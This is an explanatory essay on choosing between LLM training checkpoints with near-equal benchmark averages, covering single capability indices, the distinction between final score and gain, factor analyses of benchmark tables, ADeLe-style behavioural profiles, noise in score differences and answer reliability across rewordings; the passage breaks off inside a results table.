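# Single capability scores and multi-capability behavioural profiles as measures of a model's readiness and plasticity

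## The decision to be made, and what readiness and plasticity mean

Developers train a large language model in stages, and between stages they have to choose which saved copy of the model to carry forward. They often use a capability score, a single number for the model's competence that comes from one test or an average of several. Sometimes two copies have the same score. *No Second Run* (2026), a technical report by the groups SII and Xinxu AI about a 30-billion-parameter model, lists two copies from one training run, from steps 66,000 and 87,000, with the same average of 59.20 over 22 tests. If only one of them can go on to the next stage, the average doesn't help developers choose which.

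The team trained both copies further, giving each the same two passes over 6.3 billion tokens of worked examples (a token is a word or a piece of one), and then scored them on a different set of 13 tests. The earlier copy averaged 62.55 and the later copy 63.83. Each figure comes from a single run with one random seed, and the team warns against reading much into small differences, so luck may account for part or all of the 1.28-point gap. A developer facing such a tie would want to know whether they could have used any measurement made before this training to tell the two copies apart, and how far to trust it.

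### Training stages, checkpoints and scores

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training changes the weights in many small steps, called updates. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses a huge body of web pages, documents and code, and each update makes the tokens that actually came next a little more probable. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a good deal of knowledge but follows instructions poorly. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, describe it as a starting point, since it almost always goes through more training.

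That further training, known as post-training, takes two main forms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the weights so that the model imitates worked examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and the update makes the better attempts more likely. The grades can come from human preferences, other AI models or automatic checks such as running a program against its tests, according to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers manage RL training. The updated model then makes the next batch of attempts. A model that never produces a good attempt therefore gives RL little to reinforce, which is one reason the choice of starting point matters. Real pipelines have more steps. For example, the training software behind *Olmo 3*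 (2025), an open model, also supports midtraining (a shorter continuation of pretraining on selected data) and a stage that lengthens the texts the model can handle.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the capability score is the result on one benchmark or the average over several. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports using a battery of benchmarks to choose among late checkpoints. The team chose the one from iteration 1,056,000, although they had saved later ones, up to iteration 1,067,920. They also made 22 extra candidates by averaging the weights of several checkpoints, so there can be more candidates than saved checkpoints.

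Zhang and colleagues treat checkpoint selection as a task in its own right. They hold that choosing a starting model for RL requires attention to both its current performance and its response to further training. The terms readiness and plasticity refer to these two properties, respectively.

### What the two terms leave open

Readiness is whether a model is good enough for a specified next stage of training or use. Plasticity is how much the model changes on a specified measure after a specified type and amount of further training. Both depend on these choices as well as on the model's weights.

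Which checkpoint a developer should choose can depend on what happens to the model next. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model to write and run code while it works on mathematics. They then started RL from the checkpoints after 1, 8 and 16 epochs, or passes over the fine-tuning data. The 16-epoch checkpoint had a higher pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single sampled attempt, than the 8-epoch one. But the RL runs from the 1-epoch and 16-epoch checkpoints both eventually collapsed. The higher pass@1 is a reason to prefer the 16-epoch checkpoint for release straight after SFT, but the collapse is a strong reason to avoid it if RL will follow.

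The choice of checkpoint also depends on how the outcome is measured. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied mathematical post-training to two checkpoints of one model, saved after 4.5 trillion and 4.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then tested whether this had improved reasoning outside mathematics using GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%. But more pretraining did improve performance on material like that in the training data. So the earlier checkpoint is the better choice for a developer who wants reasoning that carries over to new subjects, while a developer who cares only about the trained subject may well prefer a later one.

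Public comparisons of finished models mix up the quality of a base checkpoint with the quality of its later training. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) avoided this by giving three base checkpoints the same SFT, with 1,000 steps on one corpus and 16.8 billion tokens in all. But a learning rate (the size of the updates) that suits one checkpoint can be too large for another, so "the same training" may mean the same settings for every candidate or the same effort at finding good settings for each. These two comparisons may put different checkpoints first.

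### Where a model ends up and how far it moves

A model scores s on a test before the planned training and F on the same test afterwards, so its gain is G = F − s. Forecasting F is a different problem from forecasting G, but people often take evidence for one forecast as evidence for the other.

The amount of training data shows how they come apart. In *No Second Run*, the team found that for most models the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of fine-tuning data, and so fitted the curve

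s(N) = b + k · log₁₀(N / N₀)

where N is the amount of data, N₀ the amount at the first measurement, b the score at that point, and k the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in data. Take two invented checkpoints, with the first measurement after 100 steps of fine-tuning. Checkpoint A has b = 60 and k = 5. Checkpoint B has b = 50 and k = 12.

| Steps of fine-tuning | Score of A | Score of B | Gain of A since step 100 | Gain of B since step 100 |
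|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 62 | 5 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 74 | 10 | 24 |

At 1,000 steps, A has the higher score and B has the higher gain. The curves cross after about 2,700 steps, and B then leads in both score and gain. A developer whose budget ends at 1,000 steps and who wants the best finished model should take A, even though B gained more than twice as much. Someone deciding which model to buy more data for should consider B.

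If two checkpoints start from the same score, F and G must rank them the same way, because the subtraction removes the same amount from each. The distinction matters when the starting scores differ, as they usually do. A gain also requires the same test before and after. No gain can be calculated for the tied pair at steps 66,000 and 87,000, because 62.55 and 59.20 come from different sets of tests.

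An error in the starting score causes an opposite error in the measured gain. If a model's true starting score is 55 but it happens to score 53, its gain will seem two points larger than it was. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, measured gains on individual mathematics problems across many RL runs, and checked for this by sampling separate starting scores for the two sides of each comparison. Which of two gains is larger can also depend on the choice of scale. A rise from 50 to 60 is larger in points than a rise from 90 to 94, but the first removes a fifth of the remaining errors and the second removes two fifths.

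The literature on plasticity divides along the same line. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, define plasticity as the ability to adapt to new tasks on further training, but measure it by performance after fine-tuning, which is F. By that measure, a model that started with a high score and barely improved would count as very plastic. This matters less when all the base models start near the bottom on the task, because F and G are then nearly equal. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, also explicitly aim to predict F. They look for a function, computable from base models alone, that ranks the models in the same order as their scores after a specified post-training task.

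Other researchers measure the movement. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, calls plasticity the speed at which a model learns from further training, and points out that an ordinary evaluation, which scores answers at one moment, does not measure it. He tests each model after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 updates on a new task and subtracts the first result from the average of the later ones, so a head start does not count as learning. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning better than*, its current state, do something similar with loss, a measure of prediction error. They train a copy of a small network for K = 100 updates on a new task and compute

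Y = (1/K) · Σ (L₀ − Lₖ), summed over k = 1 to K

where L₀ is the loss before the first update and Lₖ the loss after update k. This average rewards early progress. Imagine two networks that both lower their loss by exactly 1.0 within the 100 updates. If the first makes its whole improvement at an even pace over ten updates and then stops, Y is about 0.96. If the second improves evenly over all 100, Y is about 0.51. Their final levels and total gains would be identical.

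*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses a measure that falls between the two camps. The researchers train models on one language after another, ending with Vietnamese, and take the area under the loss curve during that last step. The area is small for a model that learns quickly, but also for one that was already good at Vietnamese at the start of that step. Using "plasticity" for change from a model's own starting point, and "final level" for where it ends up, avoids most of this confusion.

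### When one measurement is enough

Let T stand for the planned training, including its data, method, amount and settings, and let Y now stand for whichever outcome the developer cares about, F or G. A behavioural profile x is a vector of separate measurements of what the model does: several skills, say, along with how reliably it repeats a correct answer and how long its responses run. The score s is sufficient for the forecast, as far as the profile goes, if

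E[Y | s, x, T] = E[Y | s, T]

for every profile that models with score s can have. In words, once the score and the planned training are known, learning the profile does not change the expected outcome. If s is the average of the entries in x, it is the profile's level, and the question becomes whether the shape (the pattern of strengths and weaknesses around that average) carries anything more. The training history h, meaning the record of what the model was trained on, in what order and with what settings, calls for a second comparison:

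E[Y | s, x, h, T] = E[Y | s, x, T]

If this fails, two models with the same score and the same profile can still have different prospects because of how they got there.

Forecasting the final level F is equivalent to forecasting the gain G, because the starting score s is already known. Since E[G | s, x, T] = E[F | s, x, T] − s, a profile that raises the forecast of the final level by two points also raises the forecast of the gain by two points. Forecasts of F look more accurate, however, because much of the spread in final scores reflects the spread in starting scores. This helps to explain why Duan found that a model's final level is easier to predict than its gain.

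Each expectation is an average over some set of checkpoints, so the choice of models matters more than the notation suggests. The score may leave out little among neighbouring checkpoints of a single run but a great deal among models from different laboratories. The planned training also belongs in the condition, because the same measurement can have different implications for different tasks. Hofmann and Mäder's predictors include terms that multiply each measurement of the network by a description of the new task, so a measurement can raise the forecast for one task and lower it for another. An expected value can also conceal risk. Two checkpoints might have the same expected result while one is much more likely to produce a run that collapses, and a developer who can make only one attempt needs the whole distribution of Y. Full sufficiency requires that this distribution, and not only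 its mean, stay the same when x or h becomes known.

The complete weights and the internal state of the optimiser (the procedure that computes the updates) are together sufficient by construction. They fix the probability of every later outcome under T, so a model's history can add nothing to them. But nobody can read a forecast directly from billions of weights. Scores and profiles are small summaries, and a history is useful if it restores information that the summary lost. A finite number of models cannot prove either equation, so researchers fit one predictor with the extra information and one without, then compare their errors on models held out of the fitting.

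Such a forecast could use four kinds of evidence. The capability score takes the least effort to obtain and is the easiest to compare across models. A profile takes more testing, but like the score it needs only the stored weights. A training probe is a short, standard burst of further training on a copy of the checkpoint. The developer records how the copy responds, then discards it. The probe takes computing time, and its value depends on how closely the burst resembles the training to come. The training history is easy to record while a run is in progress, but Hofmann and Mäder note that a forecaster that relies on it has to follow the whole run, whereas one that reads a checkpoint works on any stored model. A developer who downloads someone else's checkpoint may have almost none of its history.

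## What a single capability score can tell you

A developer who has only a checkpoint's weights can still run benchmarks on it. Researchers keep finding that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, which is the argument for reducing the results to one number. Scores in coding, mathematics and science tend to rise together from one model to the next. If they rose in perfect step, one number would be enough to predict the rest, and further measurements would add no information.

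### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A plain average is the simplest such number. But it only works if every model has taken the same tests, and it counts a point on an easy test as much as a point on a hard one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided both problems with a method close to item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. They gave each language model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

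expected score = σ(α · (C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point.

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes whose predictions together come closest to the known scores, here 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, but two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if each shares one with a third. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. The researchers therefore fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale,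 GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has an ability of 2.65.

Epoch AI, the research organisation where Ho works, publishes an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The ECI uses a more convenient scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a range of plausible values.

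Epoch AI's *Methodology* has figures for a worked prediction. Two benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles), have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Suppose a model has scored 59% on WeirdML and has never taken ARC-AGI. Running the formula backwards gives its ability:

C = 145.4 + ln(0.59 / 0.41) / 0.08 ≈ 150

Running it forwards with the other slope gives the missing score:

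σ(0.21 × (150 − 145.4)) = σ(0.966) ≈ 72%

An ability estimate based on one benchmark score is unreliable, though. If the model had scored 62% on WeirdML, its estimated ability would be about 1.6 points higher. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because ability is hard to estimate from scores near either end of the curve.

The shape of the curve also matters to anyone who measures plasticity in raw points. A rise in ability from 145 to 150 increases the expected ARC-AGI score from 48% to 72%, while a rise from 160 to 165 increases it only from about 96% to 98%. A developer who saw only the second pair of scores could easily conclude that the model had almost stopped learning.

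### How much one number explains

Ho and colleagues found that the formula accounts for about 86% of the variation in the scores (an R² of 0.86). That figure overstates how informative ability is, because some of the variation comes from differences in difficulty between benchmarks. A fairer test is how well the formula separates models within each benchmark, where the average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Based on the mean squared error over the whole table, the formula typically misses by about ten percentage points.

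Better evidence for the single ability score comes from time horizons, which were not used to fit it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known time horizons to fit a line from the ability score to the logarithm of the time horizon. On the remaining models, the line had an R² of 0.85. When they used individual benchmarks instead of the ability score, the median R² was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Six of these did better than the ability score, but each on 13 models or fewer. Combining benchmarks evidently averages out much of what is peculiar to each test.

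Developers may also need far fewer tests than they run. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores from 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled less than a quarter of the table of models and benchmarks. They built a program, BenchPress, to predict the missing scores. It converts percentages to log-odds, as in the ln(0.59 / 0.41) calculation above, and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. Each prediction starts from the overall level, adjusts for the model's strength and the benchmark's difficulty, and adds a correction based on two more numbers for each model and two for each benchmark. When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, the median prediction error was 4.6 points.

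Scores on five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) predicted the rest of a model's public scores with a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set of five gave 4.55. Both figures somewhat understate the error, because the calculation counts the five known scores as predictions with no error, and the researchers chose the benchmarks using the same table of scores on which they tested them. In a harder test on 27 newly released models, the prediction program could learn only from models released earlier. Its median error was 9.20 points with one known score for the new model and 4.83 with five.

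Most developers care more about how models rank than about their exact scores. For pairs of models at least five points apart on a benchmark, the BenchPress predictions gave the right order 92.1% of the time, which is good enough to drop clearly weaker candidates after a handful of tests. Over all pairs the figure was 83.8%, and the close pairs must account for the drop. About 136,000 of the roughly 590,000 pairs were less than five points apart. The published percentages are medians over benchmarks, but treating them as shares of pairs gives a rough estimate that the order was right for only about 56% of the close pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that BenchPress would be little help in choosing between checkpoints as close as the tied pair in *No Second Run*.

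Even real test results are unreliable for differences this small. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs of the same test can differ by 1 to 3 points, and that changing the testing software can move a score by more than 5.

### What the number leaves out

Principal component analysis is another way to estimate how many numbers are needed to summarise a table of benchmark scores. It finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, then the weighted sum that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to the raw data behind the ECI, restricted to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half of the variance. Its main weights were all positive and similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it resembles an ordinary average.

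The second component has large positive weights on tests in which a model works through a long task by operating software, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It has negative weights on VideoMME (−0.35), a test of video understanding, and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

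Claudiness was only borderline larger than the second component of randomly generated data, and the remaining components looked like noise. Epoch AI also filled gaps in the table with estimates based on similar cases, which probably removed some real differences between models. But Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own formula's errors. Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than it predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. The researchers say that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do, and that they chose it for simplicity.

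Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some subjects alongside its general index, the ECI. It gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A developer about to start mathematical RL would want the mathematics score more than the overall one.

BenchPress has a second dimension too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried different numbers of factors, the underlying quantities that a whole row of scores might depend on, and found that two gave the smallest errors in predicting hidden scores. The first factor tracks general capability. The second has coding and long-text handling at one end, and competition mathematics and web search at the other. It overlaps with Claudiness but isn't the same, so there is stronger evidence that a second dimension exists than there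 is for what it means. Earlier work that Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite links the second dimension to how much a model has already trained on the kind of task in the benchmark. This fits with the finding that giving models the same fine-tuning brings their rankings into closer agreement.

The number of factors depends on which models and tests go into the analysis. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe a 2023 factor analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks that produced three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. A year later, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 85% of the variance. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both collections.

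A dominant factor may also reflect a model's size rather than its ability. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, that this is often the case. Larger models do better at almost everything, so an analysis that ignores size tends to produce a factor that reflects it. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and these capabilities influence the scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, this statistical model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis by measures that penalise needless complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a rival method that first compresses the known scores with principal components.

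A single scale works even less well for comparing models with people. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles like those in ARC-AGI and not much better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. No single score can rank people and models correctly on both. A version of the ECI with four kinds of ability can, and it also predicts held-out scores better. But most model-benchmark pairs have no score, so repeated fits produce different sets of abilities unless the analyst adds assumptions, such as that a new release in a model family is probably better than the last.

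### Why near-equal checkpoints may be different

All of these analyses compare separate models, often of very different strength. A developer choosing between late checkpoints of one run has candidates with the same number of parameters and almost the same strength. If Kearns is right about the dominant factor, much of what that factor measures is constant across the candidates.

Statisticians call the general problem restriction of range: a quantity that explains most of the differences in a varied group may explain few of them in a group where it hardly varies. Suppose that a model's coding score is the sum of its general ability and a coding-specific part, and its mathematics score the sum of the same general ability and a mathematics-specific part. If these parts are independent and the two specific parts have equal variance, the correlation between the two scores is

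r = V_g / (V_g + V_s)

where V_g is the variance of general ability and V_s the variance of each specific part. The invented figures below give the spread of each as a standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

| Group | Spread of general ability | Spread of each specific part | Correlation of the two scores | Share of variance in first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from many developers | 20 points | 4 points | 0.96 | 98% |
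| Late checkpoints of one run | 1 point | 2 points | 0.20 | 60% |

In the first group, the coding score nearly determines the mathematics score. In the second, it predicts the mathematics score poorly, even though the specific parts vary only half as much as in the first. The 60% is also less impressive than it looks, because with two benchmarks the first component always captures at least 50% of the variance.

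This outcome isn't inevitable. If the specific spread had shrunk in the same proportion as the general one, to 0.2 points, the correlation would still be 0.96. Checkpoints of one run share their architecture and most of their training data, so their strengths and weaknesses may well stay similar. Noise could also produce a low correlation between checkpoints that have the same profile. When repeated runs of one test can differ by 1 to 3 points, noise alone could produce a specific spread of 2 points, so a developer would have to repeat the tests to see whether the same differences come back. The restriction also applies only to neighbouring checkpoints. General ability changes enormously between the first and last checkpoints of a run, and one number probably describes most of that change.

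### Predicting present scores and predicting change

BenchPress estimates what a model would score today on a test it has not been given. Success at this does not establish that the same method can forecast the model's score after more training. If the capability score s exactly determined every entry in the behavioural profile x, the profile could not improve any forecast based on s. But BenchPress's predictions are typically four or five points off, which leaves room for differences between models that may affect how they respond to further training.

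Ho and colleagues also use their scale to make forecasts. They estimate that the ability of the best models rises by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This rate describes a succession of new models, built with more computing power and better methods, so it doesn't show how much any one checkpoint's ability would change if its developer trained it for another week.

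Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Present benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but further training in mathematics should improve coding in the deep world and leave it roughly unchanged in the contingent one. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

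Two checkpoints of the same model can also differ in how far training carries over. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, the earlier checkpoint did better on science questions after mathematical training. No one could have predicted that difference from a table of finished models, each tested once, however many benchmarks it contained.

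## How to build a behavioural profile and compare two models with it

A developer whose two checkpoints have nearly equal average scores can measure several behaviours separately and look for differences that the average hides. The developer chooses what to measure, finds test questions, puts the results on a common scale, and estimates how much they could vary by chance before comparing the checkpoints. A mistake at any of these steps can hide a real difference or create a false one.

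### Choosing dimensions and questions

Each entry in a profile measures one dimension of behaviour, such as skill at mathematics. The easiest way to build a profile is to take one existing benchmark for each skill and trust its name. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tested whether the names are accurate. They defined ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of long-term knowledge, and used a language model to write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. With these questions they located the weights that seemed to matter most for an ability. They then set about 1% of the weights in one type of layer to zero and ran the damaged model on ten ordinary benchmarks. Their measure of how much a benchmark depends on an ability is

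impact = (P − Pₐ) / (P − P₀)

where P is the original score, Pₐ the score after the damage and P₀ the score from guessing. An impact of 0 means that the damage made no difference, and an impact of 1 means that the model did no better than guessing.

The abilities a benchmark depended on often didn't match its name. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) depended most on long-term knowledge and on understanding how things in a text are related, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended more on reasoning about time and everyday causes than on deduction.

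Ten human experts agreed with the intended ability for 92.2% of the questions they checked, but the weights may not match their labels as well as the questions do. Removing the "quantitative reasoning" weights lowered the score on GSM8K's arithmetic problems from 77.3% to 74.2% (3.1 points) and the score on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, from 17.9% to 13.6% (4.3 points). If these weights mainly served arithmetic, the GSM8K score should have fallen more. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that benchmarks draw on several abilities at once, but weaker evidence about which ones.

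Another approach is to rate every question in a benchmark instead of relying on the benchmark's name. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). It uses 18 rubrics, each for rating one kind of demand from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it takes. On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 corresponds to elementary school, level 3 to high school and level 5 to graduate study.

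Each question gets a rating on all 18 scales. For example, if Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, the question of where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in this way, which produced 289,944 ratings.

The ratings also show that benchmark names can be misleading. In an article promoting the method, the ADeLe Team compared what the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with what the questions required. For each benchmark, the team took all the dimensions that were claimed, measured or both, and calculated the share that were both. The highest share was 40%, for the science benchmark SciBench. Nine of the 14 benchmarks, including one called "Reasoning", got 0%.

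### Turning answers into ability scores

To score a model on one dimension, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate against the level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. They include only questions that demand at least as much on this dimension as on any other, to keep other difficulties from affecting the score. A model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning should therefore correctly answer about half of the questions that rate 4 for logical reasoning and no higher for anything else.

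These scores have an advantage over percentages, which depend on how many easy and hard questions a benchmark contains. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues object to charts that present a model's percentages on several benchmarks as a capability profile. ADeLe also calculates a model's profile from that model's answers alone, so adding new models doesn't change it. Adding models can change the results of the Epoch Capabilities Index and of factor analysis, which finds abilities by looking at how models differ. The ADeLe Team note that factor analysis misses any ability that all the models in a group share. Late checkpoints of one run are likely to share many abilities, so a fixed scale suits them better.

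The ratings can help predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly. Suppose a model has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) on four dimensions and a question demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second dimension and the model has only 2. To get more accurate predictions, the researchers trained a separate program for each model on the questions' ratings and the model's record of right and wrong answers.

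They evaluated these programs by AUROC, the probability that a program gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. Over 15 models, the average was 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for tasks left out of the program's training. For GPT-4o, the scores were 0.882 and 0.851. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure may be an AUROC mislabelled as accuracy, since an AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of predictions are correct.

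The small drop on unfamiliar tasks suggests that the ratings capture something general about what makes questions hard. But the programs learned from the ratings and the right and wrong answers without using the 18 ability scores, so their success is better evidence for the ratings than for the profiles.

In *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab reanalysed ADeLe scores for 21 models and found a weakness that matters for comparing the shapes of profiles. For example, a model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences fails a question that demands level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, because it lacks the natural science. ADeLe counts this as a failure at level 4 in formal sciences, which makes the model look weaker in that area than it is, and leaves the question out of the natural sciences score.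 The method is therefore least accurate for very uneven models, which are the ones a developer would hope a profile could identify.

ADeLe's first version contains no question rated above 5, but on every dimension at least one model now has an ability score above 5. Those scores come from extending a curve beyond the data. A developer comparing two very strong checkpoints would first have to write harder questions.

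Testing every checkpoint on 16,108 questions is slow. A smaller version, ADeLe-Light, leaves out most of the questions with similar ratings and gives consistent results. *Scales++* (2025) also uses the ratings to choose small sets of questions.

### Splitting a difference into level and shape

Suppose that two models have scores a₁ to aₖ and b₁ to bₖ on the same k skills. Let dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ be the difference on skill i, and let d̄ be the average of these differences. The total squared difference between the profiles then splits into two parts:

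Σ dᵢ² = k · d̄² + Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

The term k · d̄² is the difference in level, which is zero when the two averages are equal. The remaining term is the difference in shape, which is zero when one model outscores the other by the same amount on every skill. The split is exact. If we write each dᵢ as d̄ + (dᵢ − d̄), square it and sum over the skills, the cross terms cancel because the deviations dᵢ − d̄ add up to zero.

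Here are three invented models with scores on three skills:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |

The differences between A and B are 20, 0 and −20. Their average is 0, so the level term is 0 and the shape term is 400 + 0 + 400 = 800. A developer who looked only at the average would think A and B were equally good at everything. A and C differ by 20 points on every skill, so the level term is 3 × 400 = 1,200 and the shape term is 0. The difference between their averages fully describes how A and C differ.

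This calculation assumes that a point represents the same improvement on every skill, which is often untrue of percentage scores. On Epoch AI's curves, for example, a rise in general ability that adds 24 points on ARC-AGI may add only about 10 on WeirdML. The raw profile then changes shape even though only general ability has changed. Converting the scores to abilities before comparing them removes this effect.

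Some measurements don't belong in an average. A developer may want to know how long a model's responses are, but longer isn't always better, so response length can go in the profile as a separate entry.

### How much difference chance produces

A model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. If a model scores p% on n independent questions, the estimated variance of that score is p(100 − p)/(n − 1). With 100 questions per skill, the variance is about 21 for a score of 70%, 24 for 60% and 25 for 50%. The variance of the difference between two independent scores is the sum of their variances. The variances of the three differences between A and B add up to about 141.

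Chance adds to the shape term even if the two models are really the same. On average it adds

(1 − 1/k) · (sum of the variances of the differences)

which is ⅔ × 141 ≈ 94 for A and B. The observed 800 is far larger. If the models had the same true profile, a shape term this large would occur only about once in 5,000 comparisons. But suppose that the same scores came from 20 questions per skill. Chance would then add about 491 on average, and two identical models would produce a shape term of 800 or more about one time in five.

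Measuring more skills makes false differences more likely. If two identical models score about 60% on each of 18 skills, with 100 questions per skill, chance alone would give them an average shape term of about 824, which is more than the real difference between A and B. A developer who tests each skill separately at the usual 5% level would also have a 60% chance of finding a "significant" difference in at least one. One solution is to find the largest difference using half of the questions and check whether it appears in the other half.

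These calculations treat the two models' results as independent. But both models usually answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones, so the difference between their scores varies less than the formula suggests. A paired bootstrap accounts for this. The developer draws a new set of questions at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the models on that set. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the difference depends on the choice of questions. It doesn't show how much the results would change if the same model answered the same questions again, so the developer has to repeat the test to measure that.

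### Reliability across different wordings

Models can also differ in how dependably they answer the questions they are able to answer. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measured this by rewording questions without changing their meaning. They define the accessibility of a question q as

A_q = the probability that the model succeeds on a randomly chosen wording of q

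and estimate it by the share of wordings that the model answers correctly. They call a question reliable if the model succeeds on every wording they tried, absent if it succeeds on none, and brittle if it succeeds on some. The accessibility profile is the full set of these values over a benchmark's questions.

Two models can have the same average accessibility and behave very differently. Suppose one model always answers the same 60% of questions correctly and always fails on the rest, while another has a 60% chance of success on every question. Given five wordings of a random question, the consistent model will succeed at least once 60% of the time, and the erratic one 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). But if all five answers must be correct, the consistent model will still succeed 60% of the time and the erratic one only 8% (0.6⁵).

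Faghih and colleagues found milder versions of this in real models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had average accessibilities within 0.1 points of each other. Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points better when all five answers had to be correct, and 9.3 points worse when one correct answer was enough. In 40 of 164 pairs of models with accuracies within 3 points of each other, the more accurate model answered a smaller share of questions reliably, though this reversal was statistically significant in only 16 pairs.

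The researchers also examined 119 changes to models. These were 48 moves to a larger model, 30 switches to a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering, 21 instructions to reason step by step, and 20 attempts to find a better prompt. Similar gains in accuracy could hide very different changes in reliability:

| Change | Benchmark | Accuracy | Share of reliable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
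| Larger model (average of 10 changes) | GSM8K | +6.6 points | +13.3 points |
| Larger model (average of 9 changes) | BFCL, a test of tool use | +6.6 points | +10.1 points |
| Reasoning mode in Qwen3-8B | MMLU | +6.2 points | −4.4 points |

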